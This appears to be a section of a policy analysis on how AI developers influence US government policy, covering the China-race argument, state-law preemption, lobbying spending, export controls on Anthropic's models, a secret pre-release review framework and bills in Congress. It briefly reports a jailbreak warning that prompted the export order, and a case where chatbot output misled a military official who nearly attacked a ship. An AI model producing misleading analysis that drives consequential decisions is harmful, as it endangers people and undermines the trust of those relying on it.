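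Requests that the administration had some reason to refuse are better tests of the companies' influence. On copyright, film stars, newspapers and authors opposed the companies, and an analysis from Georgetown Law calls the plan's silence on fair use a "surprising snub" to the industry. On the H20, Anthropic lost to Nvidia, which wanted the sales and made its own national-security argument that China would otherwise build its AI on Chinese chips. Several companies claim to be helping the country beat China, so the claim alone does not decide which company officials side with. Export policy was also slow to settle. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how, for some time after officials promised to replace the three-tier rule, nobody knew what form the new one would take.

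The fight over state laws lasted longest. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he cited the race with China as the justification. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two further attempts to override state laws, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's. Neither was a statute, and OpenAI had noted in 2025 that only Congress could override state law.

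The national-security argument persuaded the White House, but it didn't persuade many state legislators, even in Trump's party. Colorado did replace its AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court and before any judge had ruled. But Colorado had already been struggling with the law, and states as a whole introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require independent audits of large developers.

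### Election money and executives in uniform

The AI industry has quickly overtaken the arms industry in political spending. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports one national standard in place of state AI laws. That is about three times what defense contractors' PACs, employees and related groups gave in the 2022 midterms. The comparison is rough because Leading the Future, unlike contractors' PACs, can accept unlimited sums from a few rich donors.

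The AI industry's political money funds opposing sides. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws, and Congress had not done so by early December. The group's spending may still have discouraged some members from supporting stricter bills, but that effect would be much harder to detect.

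Technology executives have also moved into defense posts. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Unlike retired officers who join a contractor, these executives could advise the Army while they or their former colleagues were selling to the government. No public evidence connects any of the four to a particular contract.

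Officials' past careers in technology are a poor guide to how they will treat the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, stood beside Trump at the signing of the order against state laws. Emil Michael, a former senior executive at Uber, wrote the Pentagon's main case against Anthropic. A career in technology may make officials sympathetic to the industry in general, but it evidently doesn't stop them from acting against a company that quarrels with the government.

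### How close China is, and why the answer settles little

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails the best public American models by about three months. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap for downloadable models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimates use different tests, so comparing them does not show whether the gap is changing.

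Defenders of the race argument can reasonably say that a lead of a few months is worth protecting, particularly in cybersecurity, where the country with the better model can find flaws before the other does. Anthropic added in 2025 that the theft of one frontier model could undo much of the benefit of restricting chips. But the companies' requests also assume that a particular rule would seriously affect the lead, and they offered much less evidence for that. Platformer finds it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if developers had to pay for data. Paying would raise costs, perhaps by a lot for a small developer, but large companies could still train their models.

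A 30-day delay before a model's release is easier to assess. If the American lead is three months, the delay could temporarily reduce the lead in publicly released models to two. It would not necessarily slow development of the next model, because engineers can keep working while officials test the finished one. If every release waits 30 days, the public lead stays one month shorter rather than shrinking by another month each time. Developers would lose some sales and user feedback, which could slow them a little, but this harm is far smaller than losing the race.

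Advocates can also argue for lighter rules whether the American lead over China is small or large. If China is close, they can say the United States needs lighter rules to stay ahead, and if China is far behind, they can say the lighter rules are working. An advocate who would reach the same conclusion in either case isn't relying on the size of the lead. Evidence on how much a state audit or a copyright license delays a new model would help, but the 2025 submissions contain very little of it.

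Claims about released Chinese models are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were during the supposed missile gap, because anyone can download Kimi and test it. For unreleased and military models, an official may have to rely on intelligence reports or on a developer that stands to benefit from a particular answer.

AI might also affect threat assessments directly. A missile maker has to persuade an analyst that a threat exists, but an AI developer's product may help write the analysis. Reason's October 2026 review of *Valley of Death*, Sharon Weinberger's book on technology companies and the military, recounts a CNN report that someone at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write a report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship before it realized that the chatbot's output had misled the official. Nothing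 suggests that the developer wanted this.

### How the government used the same argument

If AI matters as much to national security as developers say, the government has a strong reason to control it. In a 2025 submission, Anthropic called powerful AI a "critical national asset" and recommended export restrictions on certain models. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

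The Trump administration let companies train, test and release AI models freely until April 2026, when the unusually strong hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos began to change its approach, as AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes. On 2 June Trump signed an order for a framework under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A leaked earlier draft had asked for 90 days, so opponents of the review had won a shorter period. The order also stated that it was not intended to create a mandatory license.

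Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts. The public lost access altogether, presumably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

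Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government's decision was apparently triggered by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk, which made the government's motive hard to judge. Officials may have had a sound technical reason, but they did not make one public.

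Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet heavily on Trump and was now "reeling". The evidence from that month suggests that officials did not hesitate to restrict two of the country's leading developers, although the last step of the argument implies that they would. They may have shown restraint in how long the restrictions lasted. Both episodes ended in less than three weeks, but it is unclear whether officials relented because they needed the companies to succeed or because the companies had fixed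 the problems.

In 2025, OpenAI proposed that developers give the government early access to their models in exchange for protection from state laws. Developers now provide that access but have not received the protection. One reason is that the president can press companies for access on his own authority, while only Congress can override state laws, which leaves a company offering this trade in a weak bargaining position.

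### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. He says no single step created this system, but after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's account also refers to an "ad hoc licensing regime", so the description is not simply partisan.

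OpenAI's case supports this view better than Anthropic's does. OpenAI held back a finished model and released it widely only after officials agreed, which is how a license works. Anthropic's models were already in use, so the order against them was closer to a product recall. The order still matters because it shows what a company might suffer if it ignored a request. Suppose a 30-day delay does a developer 10 units of harm, and an 18-day shutdown after release does 50, counting lost sales and customers' trust. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks the chance of a shutdown would otherwise be above 20%, even if no law requires it to.

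One legal objection is that the president cannot create a licensing requirement on his own. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. Export controls have that basis, but Congress did not write them to regulate the release of AI models at home. The restrictions on Anthropic ended before courts had much time to consider them. A developer that challenges such restrictions has to bear the losses while it waits for a ruling.

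The framework's secrecy makes Conner's claim hard to evaluate and more worrying. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat favored and disliked companies alike. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who delays one developer's model while approving one from a competitor in which he has invested.

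The framework doesn't apply to open models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on voluntary cooperation. American developers can therefore argue against long reviews, because customers who can't get a new American model might download a Chinese one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on release could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The race argument can thus be used against the controls it helped to justify. Which use prevails may depend on whether officials fear Chinese competition more than the models themselves.

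### Bills in Congress and companies that ask for rules

Members of Congress have moved away from what the companies wanted on state laws. The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It did not pass. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would at first have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed replacing this ban with a minimum standard that states could exceed. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

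Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised bill with two newer ones, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Members of Congress introduce far more bills than they pass, so these bills are far from proving that Congress can regulate the industry. They do suggest that talk of a race with China no longer stops members from proposing strict rules.

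Developers have sometimes asked for such rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, a law professor, observes that Amodei presumably did not have the export order against Anthropic in mind. In March 2023 Elon Musk incorporated xAI and signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

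Arms makers seldom ask for more regulation of their main product, so these requests weaken a simple comparison between them and AI companies. But regulation can also serve a company's interest. If a safety review costs $10 million, a developer with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up may have to give up. A pause can help a newcomer catch up, and an audit rule can help a company that already does audits. OpenAI's position also followed the politics. It favored licensing in 2023, when governments were worried about AI, and a "purely voluntary" arrangement in 2025, when the new administration was not worried. Amodei's request is harder to explain by self-interest, because he asked for a power that the government could use against Anthropic, at a time when it was already punishing the company.

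### Developers and weapons makers compared

Favorable rules do not by themselves make the government dependent on a developer. Faster permits and looser state laws help all American developers, including new ones, so the government may end up with more suppliers. In its 2025 submission, Google asked agencies to buy from several vendors whose products work together, which would make suppliers easier to replace. A buyer can also usually find another seller when the product is a copy of a commercial one, and an official quoted in Reason's review told CNN that the AI at Special Operations Command is mostly such copies.

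The third step is most likely to hold where a developer builds something only for the government. OpenAI proposed that the government pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks with no commercial market, such as nuclear work. Because no other customer would fund a competing model, the government could be locked in, as it is with the F-35, unless it secured the rights to the model and its training data before choosing a developer.

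AI developers have much weaker ties to congressional districts than defense contractors do. A weapons plant employs thousands of people for decades, while a data center needs many workers during construction and few afterward. Conner describes growing public anger at data centers. OpenAI seems to have recognized the advantage of local ties, since it suggested research hubs matched to each state's industries, such as AI for farming in one state and for power generation in another. If companies spread work this way, members of Congress might defend them as they defend shipyards, but there is little sign of this so far.

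Developers know more than officials do about how a model was trained, though even developers can't fully predict what it will do. The government is better informed about the prices of AI models than about the prices of submarines, because it can see what other customers pay for the models. Early access should also help the government learn more about what new models can do.

SpaceX complicates the comparison because it now owns xAI. The government therefore buys AI from a company it also needs to launch satellites and astronauts. It can replace xAI's model fairly easily, but it might hesitate to punish SpaceX.

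In the table, "leverage" means a developer's bargaining power against the government, relative to that of a large weapons maker.

| | Weapons primes | AI developers | Effect on developers' leverage | How sure the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | One to four for most major weapon types | Four signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 | Lowers it | Strong, though a few companies lead |
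| Ease of switching | Often takes years and a new factory | Quick for office chatbots, slow for targeting systems | Lowers it | Moderate; Toh and Mullins found no public proof that the Pentagon had adequately replaced Claude |
| Non-military revenue | Small; the US government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue | Large; Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was probably under 5% of its revenue | Raises it, since they can refuse terms | Moderate, because secret contracts and sales through partners are missing |
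| Jobs by district | Work in every state and most districts | Few permanent jobs at each data center | Lowers it | Weak; nobody has measured the effect on votes |
| Who knows more about the product | The company, especially about costs | The developer, but the government can test models and compare prices | Probably lowers it | Weak, since the testing framework is secret |
| The state's power to punish | Limited when no one else can build the weapon | Designations and export controls, which also threaten commercial sales | Lowers it | Strong that the government can do quick damage, weak on what courts will allow |
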